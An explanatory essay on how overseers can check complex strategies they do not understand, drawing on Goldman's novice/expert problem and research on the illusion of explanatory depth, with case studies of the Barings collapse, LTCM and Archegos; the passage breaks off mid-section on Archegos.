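# Can Overseers Check Complex Strategies They Do Not Understand?

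## Overseeing a strategy one does not understand

Oversight means approving, checking or stopping decisions that someone else makes. A bank's directors oversee its managers, who oversee its traders. Auditors and government examiners check all of them, and lenders and investors monitor the firms that hold their money. Overseers often know less about the work than the people doing it. This does little harm when the result is easy to see. A homeowner who could not wire a house can still tell whether the lights come on, but not whether a cable inside the wall will overheat in five years. Limited knowledge becomes a problem when an overseer must approve or reject a plan that only its author can explain and whose faults may stay hidden for years.

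An overseer here is anyone whose job is to approve, check or stop another's decisions, including a director, a lender or the user of an AI system. A strategy is a plan of linked decisions whose merit depends on how they work together. Examples are a trading book (everything a trader currently owns and owes) and the work of an AI agent, a system that carries out a task through many actions of its own, such as writing and running code. The links between decisions make a strategy hard to check. Every purchase in a trading book can look sensible while the whole book depends on one event not happening. Similarly, someone can read a program and find each line reasonable without knowing whether the program works.

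Domain understanding means being able to explain how a strategy produces its results, what would make it fail, and what its results should look like. People can have some of this understanding without the rest. For example, a lender who could not run a farm may still know that farms have bad harvests, and so question a farm that reports none.

### Fraud, hidden risk and honest error

A strategy can be bad in different ways. In a fraud, the author knowingly reports false positions or results. In an honest error, the author believes in the strategy and reports truthfully, but has made a mistake, such as a slip in a formula or a bug in a program.

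Hidden risk is harder to picture, because the records are all accurate. An insurer might collect $1 million a year to cover a town against floods. If each year brings a 5 percent chance of a flood that costs the insurer $30 million, it loses an average of $500,000 a year. Yet it has about a 60 percent chance of going any given ten years without a flood, in which case it would have collected $10 million and an auditor would find all of it.

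These categories overlap. An author who foresees a flood and keeps quiet is close to committing fraud, while one who never thought about floods has made an honest error. The distinction is still useful because different evidence exposes each failure. A phone call to the bank that supposedly holds the assets can expose an invented balance, but it would have found nothing wrong with the flood insurer, and it would not find a mistake in a formula.

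### Goldman's novice

Philosophers call a version of this problem the novice/expert problem. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor. Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) gave the question its modern form. His novice listens to two putative experts who contradict each other, and either has no opinions in their field or does not trust his own opinions enough to use them. John Hardwig had earlier called a layperson's reliance on an expert necessarily blind. Goldman disagrees, arguing that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons may still have reason to think that one expert's reasons are better than the other's. He examines five possible sources of such evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from further experts, appraisals by those who certify expertise, interests and biases, and track records.

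Judging the experts' arguments demands the most of the novice. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if the novice is in no position to establish its truth, and exoteric if the novice is, and he expects a large share of any expert's premises to be esoteric. The novice is also badly placed to judge whether the premises support the conclusion. The novice is left to compare how well the experts respond to each other. If one expert answers every point and the other leaves points unanswered, the novice can infer that the first probably knows more, without judging any of the answers. Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can win on polish alone. Many overseers cannot make the comparison at all, because they hear from only one expert, the strategy's author.

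Agreement from other experts asks the novice to know how those experts reached their views. Goldman makes the point with Bayes' rule, under which a piece of evidence counts by a ratio: how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. When experts X and Y both call a strategy sound, their joint weight is

[P(X approves, if sound) ÷ P(X approves, if unsound)] × [P(Y approves, given that X does, if sound) ÷ P(Y approves, given that X does, if unsound)]

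Suppose that X approves 80 percent of sound strategies and 40 percent of unsound ones. The first bracket is then 2, and a novice who began at even odds should be 67 percent confident that a strategy is sound once X approves it. If Y has the same rates, judges separately and also approves, the second bracket is also 2, the product is 4, and the novice's confidence should rise to 80 percent. But if Y always copies X, the second bracket is 1, and the novice should stay at 67 percent no matter how many others copy X too. The second bracket is still 1 if Y copies X only some of the time, provided Y is just as likely to go along with X when X is wrong as when X is right.

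David Coady objects to this part of Goldman's account in *When experts disagree*. He accepts that counting the experts on each side is often a bad way to decide whom to believe, but denies the general principle that a dependent opinion adds nothing, and argues that Goldman's formal case for it needs an illegitimate assumption. The objection may have some force. If a pension fund compares thirty investors and then copies one of them, it no longer has an opinion of its own, but its choice is still some evidence about the investor it chose. How much evidence depends on whether the fund really made the comparison, which an outsider can seldom see.

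A novice who relies on credentials and ratings has to trust the certifier. Goldman treats credentials and ratings as another form of agreement, since authorities certify people who have mastered the methods and accept the propositions that the authorities consider fundamental. If a whole field shares a bias, its credentials reflect that bias.

An outsider can more easily find out about an expert's interests. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published cancer-drug studies, in which 38 percent of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those with drug-company sponsors. A difference like that helps a novice choose between two experts when only one has something to gain. It helps an overseer less, because a strategy's author nearly always has something to gain, whether the strategy is good or bad.

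Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence, but it seems that someone who cannot answer a field's questions could not judge the answers either. His solution is that a statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day could see whether it happens. If an expert is repeatedly right about such things, the novice can know that the expert has some method without knowing what it is. Goldman's examples, such as picking the right medicine from tens of thousands or landing a spacecraft on the moon, have so many possible answers that luck is a poor explanation for success. Whether a strategy made money this year has only two possible answers, so luck is a more plausible explanation. The flood insurer would have passed that test ten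 times in a row, and there are theorems on how little such a record can prove.

### Checks that need no understanding

The later paper *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* urges philosophers to give the problem up. It says a novice can assess either the issue or the people who testify about it. Overseers have more options than Goldman's novice because they can demand records, call in third parties and forbid actions. An indirect check is one that does not require understanding the strategy, and five kinds recur in finance and in the supervision of AI systems.

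| Indirect check | What the overseer does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Existence check | Asks an independent party whether the reported positions or results are real | Hidden risk and honest error, since a real position can be a bad one |
| Track record | Looks at how the strategy has done so far | Large losses that have not happened yet, and invented results |
| Reputation | Relies on credentials, past employers and the trust of others | Whatever those others also failed to check |
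| Limits and risk figures | Caps the size of positions or of the estimated loss, and steps in when a figure passes the cap | Anything the figures leave out or get wrong |
| Second expert | Brings in someone with domain understanding to examine the strategy | Whatever the second expert takes from the first on trust |

Track records, reputation and second experts come directly from Goldman's list. The existence check resembles his point about eyewitnesses, that a juror who did not see the crime can still find out whether the witness was at the scene. Limits do not show whether the author is right, but they reduce the harm if the author is wrong, provided that the figures they rely on are sound. If the author also supplies those figures, the overseer must still trust the author.

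In a plausibility check, the overseer judges whether the reported result could have come from the strategy as the author describes it. This check is not in the table because it requires some understanding of the domain, though perhaps not much. If the flood insurer reported its usual profit in a year when the river flooded, an overseer who knew only that insurers pay for flood damage would have reason to object.

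### Why confidence and understanding come apart

Goldman's novices know they are novices, but an overseer may wrongly believe they understand a strategy and so have little reason to consult a second expert.

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil ran the best-known experiments on this feeling in 2002 and called what they found the illusion of explanatory depth. Gaviria and Corredor (2024) describe the procedure in *Understanding, fast and shallow*. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of low, middling and high understanding of a crossbow (Wilson, *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*). They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, including zippers and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read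 an expert's explanation. Finally, they rated themselves again.

The ratings fell after people tried to explain. Gaviria and Corredor, using two of the original studies, put the drop at 0.49 standard deviations, a moderate effect. But people's ratings of how well they knew facts, procedures and stories, such as capital cities, how to cook pasta or the plots of films, hardly changed. People mainly overestimated their understanding of how things work, which is the part of domain understanding that an overseer most needs.

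Some of the drop may be regression to the mean, since people who mark an extreme rating by mistake tend to mark a more ordinary one next time. Wilson raises this as a rival explanation, and also reports an experiment by other researchers in which copying out an explanation lowered ratings, though by less than composing one did. Regression alone would not easily explain why ratings for facts and procedures do not drop. It also fits poorly with Wilson's second experiment, which ran the procedure twice, a week apart, and found a larger drop the second time.

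There are several explanations for the illusion, and all may be partly right. The traditional one is that people recognise the general causal outline of a thing and mistake that for an ability to explain it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts make it work. A third explanation is that people fail to separate their own knowledge from what others around them know. Wilson describes a study in which participants rated their understanding of invented phenomena more highly when they learned that scientists understood the phenomena and that the information was easy to get. A director whose firm employs the strategy's author is in much the same position. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that the illusion will grow as search engines and AI systems make other people's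 knowledge easier to reach.

Training does not reliably stop people from overestimating how well they can explain something. Gaviria and Corredor cite research in which graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field of study, but not everyday ones. Rank seems to matter only slightly. In *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) ran three studies with 607 people in total, manipulating or measuring how powerful participants felt. Power raised general overconfidence but had only a small effect on this illusion of being able to explain things.

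Overseers could run the same test on themselves by trying to write down how a strategy makes its money before approving it. There is good evidence that this reduces false confidence. Humiston (2023), in *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion*, reproduced the fall in self-ratings with a much larger sample than earlier studies had used. It is less clear how people behave afterwards. An earlier finding, that explaining a public policy makes people's views on it less extreme, has not replicated consistently. Humiston expected people who had just failed to explain a policy to be more open to a persuasive argument about it, but they changed their position less than the control group did. Lenders with no prior opinion may not resist persuasion in the way voters do. Still, overseers who discover that they do not understand a strategy will not necessarily become more willing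 to take advice.

### Calibration

Calibration is how well a person's stated confidence matches how often that person is right. Suppose an overseer approves 20 strategies, each time reporting 90 percent confidence that the strategy is sound. If 18 turn out to be sound, the overseer is well calibrated. If only 12 do, the overseer was right 60 percent of the time and is overconfident by 30 percentage points. In that second case, a colleague who reported 60 percent confidence in each of the same strategies would be perfectly calibrated without knowing any more about them.

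*Confidence and knowledge calibrations after reading an introductory text on a complex topic* (2025) reports three experiments in which people read either an introduction to natural selection or an unrelated text. Those who read the introduction became more confident that they understood natural selection. A board's briefing paper is also an introductory text, usually written by the strategy's supporters, and it may have the same effect on board members.

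Measuring calibration requires many judgments with known outcomes. Experiments with AI advisers can provide these, but a board of directors seldom can. Even a well-calibrated overseer can still make bad decisions. For example, an overseer who is 95 percent confident each January that the flood insurer will get through the year without a claim is perfectly calibrated, but still loses an average of half a million dollars a year by approving the business.

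## Barings, 1995: managers and an unexplained profit

The managers of Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, thought they understood their most profitable trader. Nick Leeson ran the bank's futures business in Singapore, and by the time the bank collapsed on 26 February 1995 he had secretly lost £827 million. Closing his positions raised the loss to £927 million, while the bank's recorded capital was about £350 million, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995).

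Two official inquiries followed. The Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995) gave the British account that July. Michael Lim and Nicky Tan, accountants appointed as inspectors by Singapore's finance ministry, gave a harsher account later that year. The British inquiry had gaps because Leeson declined to help and legal obstacles kept some Singapore documents from the Board.

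### The strategy that London approved

Leeson had permission to trade futures on the Nikkei 225, an index of Japanese share prices. The buyer of such a future gains when the index rises, and the seller gains when it falls. Nearly identical Nikkei futures traded on the Osaka exchange and on SIMEX, the Singapore exchange. Each index point was worth ¥500 on a Singapore contract and ¥1,000 on an Osaka one.

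Prices on the two exchanges sometimes differed briefly. Suppose the future costs 19,000 in Singapore and 19,010 in Osaka. The trader buys two contracts in Singapore, sells one in Osaka and waits for the prices to meet. If they meet at 18,500, the trader loses ¥500,000 in Singapore, gains ¥510,000 in Osaka and keeps ¥10,000. The profit would be the same if they met at 20,000. This is arbitrage (buying and selling the same thing in two markets to earn the price difference), and Barings called its version "switching". Leeson also switched futures on Japanese government bonds.

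Each trade earns very little, so an arbitrageur has to make many. The trades also tie up cash, because each exchange requires a deposit against possible losses, called margin, and doesn't reduce it to reflect the matching position on the other exchange. Managers in London therefore expected large volumes and regular requests for money.

### What Leeson did instead

In July 1992, within days of the firm's first trades on SIMEX, Leeson opened account 88888. He described it as an error account, which holds mistaken trades until someone sorts them out. He then had the software changed to omit the account from the trading reports sent to London, and used the account to bet on Japanese shares and bonds.

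He lost money almost from the start, but he could make the official switching accounts look profitable by trading with himself. In a cross trade, one firm acts as both buyer and seller. On 26 January 1995 the switching account sold 16,276 contracts to account 88888 at 18,210, and Leeson's staff entered them in the books at prices averaging 18,378. The extra 168 points, at ¥500 each, put about ¥1.37 billion (almost £9 million) of profit into the switching account and an equal loss into 88888. *Not Just One Man*, a case study that draws heavily on the British inquiry, reproduces the Board's figures for what Leeson reported and what he really made:

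| Period | Reported profit | Actual loss | Cumulative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | £8.8 million | £21 million | £23 million |
| 1994 | £28.5 million | £185 million | £208 million |
| January and February 1995 | £18.6 million | £619 million | £827 million |

In most months from February 1993, Leeson made false entries that brought the balance of account 88888 to zero at month's end, and reversed them the next day. He also sold options, which brought in cash at once and would cost him little as long as the Nikkei stayed roughly where it was. This was the same kind of bet as the flood insurer's. The Kobe earthquake of 17 January 1995 sent the index down sharply, and Leeson responded by buying an enormous number of futures. The market briefly recovered and then fell again.

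Most banks would have caught the rewritten prices quickly because they separate the traders in the front office from a back office that records trades, compares them with the exchange's reports and handles the money. A trader who invents a price then has to get it past someone else, but in Singapore the back-office staff worked for Leeson.

### What people made of the profit

At one point Barings' managers acknowledged that Leeson's arbitrage produced over 60 percent of the bank's worldwide revenue from derivatives, which are contracts, such as futures and options, whose value depends on the price of something else. Brown and Steenbeek report in *Doubling* that the group that included Leeson's business made five times its planned operating profit for 1994.

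Peter Baring, the chairman, concluded that it was "not actually terribly difficult" to make money in securities. Ron Baker and Mary Walz, two of the bank's most senior derivatives managers, credited good communication between offices and a large flow of client orders. The Board thought this explanation suggested that Baker and Walz did not understand the business, because the exchanges were open and competitive. Andrew Tuckey, the deputy chairman, recalled a discussion of the question "if we can do it, can't somebody else do it?" Tuckey worried about how to protect the bank's position, but the absence of competitors was a reason to doubt that the profit existed.

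Senior managers also assumed that most of the profit came from Nikkei futures, but in 1994 those supposedly made $7.36 million, compared with $37.5 million for bond futures. The managers could outline switching, and seem to have mistaken that for knowing how it earned so much. People in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments similarly overestimated how well they understood zippers. In his memoir *Rogue Trader* (1996), Leeson claims that nobody in London "dared ask a stupid question" for fear of looking silly. He had a strong motive to spread the blame, but his claim would help explain why these misunderstandings persisted.

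### What people made of the cash

*Derivatives Debacles* (Kuprianov 1995) reports that Barings had sent £742 million to Singapore by 24 February 1995, more than twice the group's reported capital. It had sent £521 million of that since the end of December. Managers in London believed that much of the money was being lent to clients who could not post margin in time. Kenneth Clarke, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, told Parliament that Barings had apparently lent clients more than £300 million while holding only about £31 million of their collateral (Hansard 1995). The bank's credit committee never formally reviewed the loans, and nobody asked who the clients were, although the Singapore office had only one outside client of its own.

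Some of the staff noticed that something was wrong. From November 1994 the requests for money were usually for a round sum, split equally between clients' positions and the bank's own, and the Board thought it "beyond all possibility" for that to happen on most days. David Hughes, who managed the treasury department, remembered people saying "this cannot be right". Tony Hawes, the group treasurer, also distrusted the figures, but he mistook the fraud for sloppy bookkeeping and planned a visit to Singapore when he might have stopped the money. According to documents described in *Errors that let Leeson ruin bank* (Gleeson and Eisenhammer, 1995), the amount that Barings could not reconcile grew from £22 million at the end of 1993 to £306 million.

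### Auditors, the Bank of England and the exchanges

Barings' internal auditors had found the central weakness by August 1994. They called Leeson's control of both offices "an excessive concentration of powers" and recommended taking four duties away from him, including signing off the reconciliations with SIMEX. Simon Jones, the regional operations manager, told them Leeson would stop immediately, but he kept all four. The auditors still believed the profits Leeson reported, and they advised retaining him for as long as possible because losing him to a competitor would erode those profits (The Independent's *Dutch clinch Barings deal*).

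Deloitte & Touche, the Singapore firm's external auditors for 1992 and 1993, checked that balances existed by confirming them with SIMEX and customers, but Leeson had brought account 88888 to zero at the end of each year. The High Court ruled in 2003 that the auditors could reasonably assume that an account with no balance had no open positions, according to Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)*. The court found them negligent on two narrower points. They had accepted that a payment received on 1 October 1992 belonged in the books for 30 September, and they had not investigated an oddity in the 1993 accounts. SIMEX required the firm to collect more margin from customers than it had to deposit with the exchange, so the firm should have held more customer margin than SIMEX owed it. The accounts showed the reverse, a sign that the firm was trading for itself.

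Coopers & Lybrand took over for 1994 and judged the Singapore controls satisfactory. In January 1995 it found that about £50 million, apparently due from an American investment firm, had never arrived. *Barings was warned twice about disaster* (Eisenhammer, 1995) reports that executives told the bank's risk committee this was an "operational error".

The Board thought it reasonable that the Bank of England had relied on Barings' explanations of its profits, but was more critical of how the Bank had handled a limit on large exposures. Banks had to give notice before taking on any exposure above 25 percent of their capital. In 1993 the Bank of England informally relaxed this rule for Barings, and it took almost two years to reimpose the limit. The Board could not determine whether the delay contributed to the collapse. Still, supervisors can apply such a limit without understanding switching.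 The Singapore inspectors found that even the inaccurate figures Barings supplied for the end of 1994 showed a breach.

SIMEX came close to uncovering the fraud. On 11 January 1995 its head of audit wrote to Barings in Singapore that account 88888 had a margin shortfall of more than $100 million, and suggested that Barings was breaking the exchange's rule against financing customers' positions. Jones let Leeson draft the reply, and nobody sent a copy to London's operational heads. Hawes, who believed that opposite positions in Osaka offset the Singapore ones, met SIMEX officials in February and assured them that Barings could pay. Osaka regularly published a list of its most active traders' positions, which would have shown that Barings was a heavy buyer there too. Kuprianov writes that SIMEX officials apparently never consulted it.

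### Could arbitrage have earned that much?

A manager who had never traded a future could have tested Leeson's profit with one multiplication. An arbitrageur can earn no more than the price gap on each contract times the number of contracts:

maximum profit = price gap in points × ¥500 × number of Singapore contracts

Suppose, for illustration, that the gap averages 10 points and that Leeson switches 20,000 contracts a month, catches the whole gap every time and pays no costs. In a year he would make 10 × ¥500 × 240,000, or ¥1.2 billion, which is about £7.7 million at ¥155 to the pound. He reported £28.5 million for 1994. On the same assumptions he would make about £1.3 million in January and February 1995, but he reported £18.6 million.

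This would not prove fraud, because Leeson could have earned the 1994 figure honestly by switching about 74,000 contracts a month at the same gap. But the manager would have something specific to ask about, and could check the gap against prices from the two exchanges. The number of contracts would be harder to check, since many of Leeson's trades with himself took place on the exchange floor and would have inflated any count. The Nikkei profit alone, less than £5 million in 1994, would pass the test. Most of the supposed profit came from bond futures, which would need a separate calculation.

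The direction of the cash was perhaps a better clue. On 24 February, managers in London believed that Leeson had sold about 30,000 Nikkei contracts in Singapore and bought the equivalent in Osaka. Because the Nikkei fell after the earthquake and again later in February, the Singapore sales should have been gaining, and SIMEX should have been paying Barings. Yet the Singapore office kept asking for more cash. Initial deposits and loans to clients could explain some of the requests, but hardly hundreds of millions in eight weeks, half of it supposedly for the bank's own matched positions.

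### Basic controls or a lack of understanding?

The Board blamed "a failure of management and other internal controls of the most basic kind", and concluded that the business's complexity was not the cause. Yet its first lesson was that managers have a duty to understand their businesses fully. Both statements can be true if what the managers failed to understand was fairly elementary, such as that nearly riskless trades in a competitive market should not make very large profits. The Reserve Bank of Australia accepts the Board's conclusion but adds that the authorised business provided camouflage. That business involved huge positions in two countries and four subsidiaries, which Barings treated sometimes as clients and sometimes as parts of itself.

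Existence checks could have exposed most of the fraud. SIMEX's records listed 88888 as a client account of Barings' London office, so London could have found it by asking the exchange for every position held in the bank's name. London could also have asked clients whether they had borrowed the £300 million. These requests would have had to be broad, because Deloitte & Touche had confirmed balances and still missed an account that stood at zero. The examiners who later visited Bernard Madoff's firm faced the reverse problem, because the firm reported trades that nobody had made. The replies to London's requests would also have had to reach someone who did not work for Leeson, which is why separating trading from record-keeping matters.

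The discovery began with Tony Railton, a settlements clerk who had travelled to Singapore with Hawes. He could not reconcile the accounts and found a discrepancy of $190 million. On 23 February he finally got Leeson into a meeting and began asking about it. Leeson said he would be back shortly, but left the country that evening. Railton and others searched Leeson's private records and quickly found the losses.

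Railton did not need to understand arbitrage to see that the accounts did not match. Understanding it was more useful months earlier, for recognising that there was something to look for, because the size of the profit, the direction of the cash and the margin oddity in the 1993 accounts were warnings only to someone who knew what normal figures looked like. According to the documents that Gleeson and Eisenhammer describe, floor traders in Singapore knew that much of the arbitrage was fictitious, so a second expert might have settled the matter in an afternoon. Routine reconciliation would have made this expertise less important, because clerks would have compared the records whether or not anyone was suspicious.

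The Singapore inspectors put more weight on managers' ignorance, and were also more doubtful that it was genuine. They found "institutional incompetence" and a general lack of understanding of futures among senior executives, according to the South China Morning Post's *Barings management blamed for collapse*. But they called it "implausible" that managers had believed in very good returns at little or no risk, and wrote that managers could have remained ignorant of account 88888 only if they had "persistently shut themselves from the truth" (The Independent's *Cover-up sealed the fate of Barings*). They accused Peter Norris, the chief executive, and James Bax, the head of the Singapore office, of playing down the missing £50 million. Both denied it. Brown and Steenbeek also mention a suggestion that managers may have known of the bets and let them grow as the only chance of avoiding disaster.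 Railton's persistence makes a plan shared across the bank seem unlikely, though a few executives could still have known more than they admitted.

In 1998 an English judge, Mr Justice Jonathan Parker, banned Tuckey, Baker and a third director, Anthony Gamby, from running companies for between four and six years. He did not need to find that they had been dishonest. He ruled that they had been seriously incompetent because they failed to understand switching and keep informed about it. *Directors' Duties* sets out the standard he applied. Directors have a continuing duty to know enough about the company's business to do their jobs. They may delegate work and trust the people who do it to a reasonable extent, but they must still supervise them.

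## Long-Term Capital Management and Archegos: lenders who saw part of the position

Barings' senior executives had a poor grasp of futures, but the banks that lent to Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) traded futures, bonds and swaps every day. LTCM was a hedge fund, a private investment pool for institutions and wealthy people. It opened in 1994, and its partners included two Nobel laureates and a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Between January and September 1998 it lost almost 90 percent of its capital. Fourteen of the firms that dealt with it then put in about $3.6 billion for 90 percent of the fund, because they expected to lose more if it defaulted.

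Two official reports describe what those firms had known. The General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, published *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999). The President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the two market regulators, published *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999). LTCM's positions were real, so a check that they existed would have found nothing wrong.

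### Bets that price gaps would close

Suppose two bonds promise nearly identical payments, but one is easier to resell and costs $100, while the other costs $99. A fund buys the cheaper bond and sells the other short, which means borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later. As with Barings' switching, the fund makes $1 when the two prices meet, whatever that price is. But if the gap first widens to $3, the fund is down $2, and lenders may want cash before the gap closes.

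A dollar on each pair of bonds is not much, so LTCM borrowed heavily to hold many pairs. At the end of 1997 it had $28 of assets for every $1 of its own capital. At that ratio, a fall of less than 4 percent in the value of the assets would use up the capital unless gains elsewhere offset it. By the end of August 1998 LTCM also held derivatives with a notional value of about $1.4 trillion. Notional value is the sum used to calculate payments, and it is usually far larger than the amount at risk. If two firms swap a fixed interest rate for a floating one on $100 million, one might owe the other only $500,000 a year.

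A lender would not have learned much from these figures, because Goldman Sachs had 34 times as many assets as capital and $3.4 trillion of derivatives. GAO explains that the big securities firms differed from LTCM because they held less volatile assets and had other sources of income. A lender had to know what LTCM's trades had in common to see the danger.

LTCM had spread its money across many countries but made much the same bet in each, that historically wide gaps between the prices of related investments would narrow. In August 1998, Russia devalued the rouble and stopped paying some of its debts, and investors everywhere rushed into the safest, most easily sold assets. The gaps widened around the world at once, and LTCM lost $1.8 billion that month. It had said that its fund was about as risky as investing the same money in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, without borrowing.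 The President's Working Group said that LTCM's lenders may have believed this or had risk models that produced similar estimates.

So the lenders, despite their expertise, did not fully understand the domain, because they did not see what would make the strategy fail. LTCM's partners missed it too, and more experts of the same kind might not have helped. But the lenders also had no idea of something simpler, the size of the whole position.

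### What each lender could see

LTCM dealt with more than 75 firms. Each knew its own trades with the fund and received a balance sheet and an income statement, but these statements showed little about where the risks were concentrated. Most of the lenders did not know the scale of LTCM's trading until days before the fund nearly collapsed.

LTCM's lenders could have asked for more information. Their own policies required them to investigate a borrower's finances, management and risks, but GAO found that they did not enforce those policies. When hedge funds withheld details of their strategies, banks generally did not tighten their terms to compensate. Regulators attributed this partly to a "halo" effect, in which lenders relied on the partners' credentials instead of analysing the credit. LTCM's returns of about 40 percent in both 1995 and 1996 would have strengthened this effect. The business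 was also profitable, and banks relaxed their standards to compete for it. LTCM persuaded some of them to waive initial margin, the deposit taken at the start of a trade.

Other firms refused to deal with LTCM on such terms. LTCM's officials said these firms believed the fund would not disclose enough about its strategies. A lender does not need to understand bond trading to refuse credit to a borrower who won't explain what the credit is for. Lenders who refuse such borrowers do lose some customers, though, and competitors who accept them will look smarter for as long as the borrowers keep paying.

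LTCM's 75 lenders were relying on the same credentials, the same track record and the same thin accounts. As in Goldman's argument about experts who copy each other, each additional lender was weak evidence that the fund was sound, though outsiders could see 75 endorsements. Regulators relied on the lenders in turn. Days before federal officials visited LTCM to discuss its problems, Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that hedge funds were "strongly regulated by those who lend the money". The Federal Reserve had surveyed large banks the previous winter and concluded that their procedures were adequate, but its examiners had not independently verified what the banks were doing.

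The futures regulator had the most revealing document, LTCM's 1997 accounts, which showed both the 28-to-1 ratio and more than $1 trillion of derivatives. Its staff received over 1,000 such statements a year and checked them for compliance, not prudence. Bank examiners missed LTCM because they measured each bank's exposure after subtracting the collateral it held, and on that measure LTCM looked small.

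### Why margin works, and when it stops working

A lender that collects margin does not need to judge the borrower's strategy. Variation margin is cash paid, often daily, to settle gains and losses that have already happened. Initial margin is a deposit that covers further losses between the borrower's last payment and the time the lender finishes selling the borrower's positions.

Suppose a bank finances $100 million of shares for a fund, and the fund stops paying. The bank sells the shares, and its loss is

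loss = fall in the shares' value before the bank has sold them − initial margin

or zero if the margin is larger. The table uses invented price falls to show how much depends on who else is selling.

| Initial margin | Bank's loss if it sells alone and the price falls 10% | Bank's loss if many lenders sell and the price falls 35% |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | None | $15 million |
| $7.5 million | $2.5 million | $27.5 million |
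| None | $10 million | $35 million |

With a $20 million deposit, the bank does not need to know why the fund liked these shares. It only needs to estimate how far the price might fall while it sells them. But that estimate depends on how many other lenders are financing the same shares, which a lender cannot know if it sees only its own trades. If several lenders sell at once, a deposit that would more than cover one lender's losses from selling alone can be far too small.

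LTCM's lenders mostly collected variation margin and did not ask for enough initial margin to cover future losses. The President's Working Group thought that collateral may have given them a false sense of security. As the fund weakened in September 1998, the lenders demanded as much cash as they could, in many cases by valuing its positions at what a forced sale might fetch. Each demand was sensible for the lender that made it, but together they drained the cash LTCM needed to stay in business and made the default that lenders were trying to guard against more likely. LTCM estimated that a default would cost its 17 largest counterparties between $3 billion and $5 billion. None of its major creditors would have gone bankrupt, but the Federal Reserve feared that so many simultaneous sales after a default could stop some markets from working.

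After this, lenders demanded more information from hedge funds, visited them and raised margins, according to surveys that GAO cites. The Working Group was not sure these changes would last, warning that "even painful lessons recede from memory with time".

### Archegos and the lenders of 2021

Archegos Capital Management, which managed the fortune of the New York investor Bill Hwang, had a simple strategy of making very large bets that the shares of a few companies would rise. It placed most of these bets through total return swaps, in which a bank pays the client any rise in a share's price, and the client pays the bank a fee plus any fall. The bank usually buys the shares to cover what it may owe.

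In the week of 22 March 2021 several of those shares fell sharply, and Archegos could not meet its margin calls. On 25 March it told its lenders that it had $120 billion of positions, including bets on falling prices, and only $9 billion to $10 billion of capital left. The banks lost about $10 billion in total, and Hetzner (2021) attributes just over half of that to Credit Suisse. Credit Suisse's loss of about $5.5 billion was more than 340 times the $16 million it had earned from Archegos in 2020.

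Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) sets out the findings of the law firm Paul, Weiss, which investigated for the bank's board with access to more than 10 million documents and other records. Archegos probably deceived the bank about the full extent of its positions, but the investigators did not accept this as an excuse, because the bank's own records already showed the danger.

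Unlike LTCM's partners, Hwang had a poor reputation. His previous fund had pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2012, and Hong Kong had banned him from trading there in 2014. Credit Suisse reviewed the relationship twice and approved it both times, citing strong returns and Archegos's own description of its compliance as "best in class". Credit Suisse relaxed its standards for him anyway, which suggests that the outstanding reputations of LTCM's partners only partly explain why their lenders did the same. Lenders also seem to have found reasons to trust a client they wanted to keep.

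### How the protection wore away

Until 2019 Archegos posted initial margin averaging about 20 percent on its swaps with Credit Suisse. It then asked for better terms, saying that another bank required less, and Credit Suisse cut the standard rate to 7.5 percent. There was a case for the cut at the time, because the swaps mostly bet on falling prices and so partly offset the shares Archegos held there. Within a year the swaps were mostly bets on rising prices, but Credit Suisse kept the lower rate.

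The deposit was also fixed in dollars, so the bank became less protected as the client's shares rose in price. If a client posts $7.5 million on $100 million of shares and the price doubles, the deposit covers only 3.75 percent of the position. By September 2020 the average margin on Archegos's swaps was 5.9 percent. The bank's staff had identified a software fix that would have cost about $150,000, but the business never paid for it.

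Credit Suisse had two limits for Archegos, and breaching them should have forced a decision. The first was a $20 million limit on potential exposure, an estimate of what the bank could lose if Archegos defaulted, leaving out the worst 5 percent of cases. In August 2020 that estimate was just under $530 million. The second was a $250 million limit on the estimated loss in a hypothetical market crash, which reached $828 million in July 2020.

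Staff found ways to tolerate both breaches. They distrusted the potential exposure figures because a new model had made them higher and more erratic. They replaced the severe crash scenario with a milder one called "Bad Week", and Archegos broke the limit under that too. In early 2021 they raised the limits to $50 million and $500 million while downgrading Archegos's credit rating. They also encouraged Archegos to add bets against share indexes. These bets improved the risk figures because they offset losses in a simulated crash where all shares fall together. They would offset much less if only the few companies Archegos had bet on fell.

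Credit Suisse had a more recent warning than JPMorgan's repeated breaches of its risk limits in 2012. In March 2020 another hedge fund, Malachite, defaulted and cost Credit Suisse $214 million. Malachite had also exceeded its limits, and its margin did not adjust either. The bank responded by creating a committee of senior executives to review risky clients.

### The warnings and why nobody acted

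Some people at Credit Suisse saw the problem. The credit analyst who covered Archegos complained in 2020 that a salesman still learning the job was running the team that set margins. The salesman had previously looked after the Archegos account. In February 2021 the analyst warned that Archegos held the same shares through other banks, and that if the banks all raised their margins they might force it to sell. Archegos had told Credit Suisse several times that its positions elsewhere were similar. In December it had also reported that its five largest holdings equalled 175 percent of its capital, or about $17 billion at the time. Credit Suisse never learned the full total, but it knew enough to suspect that many lenders might one day be selling the same shares.

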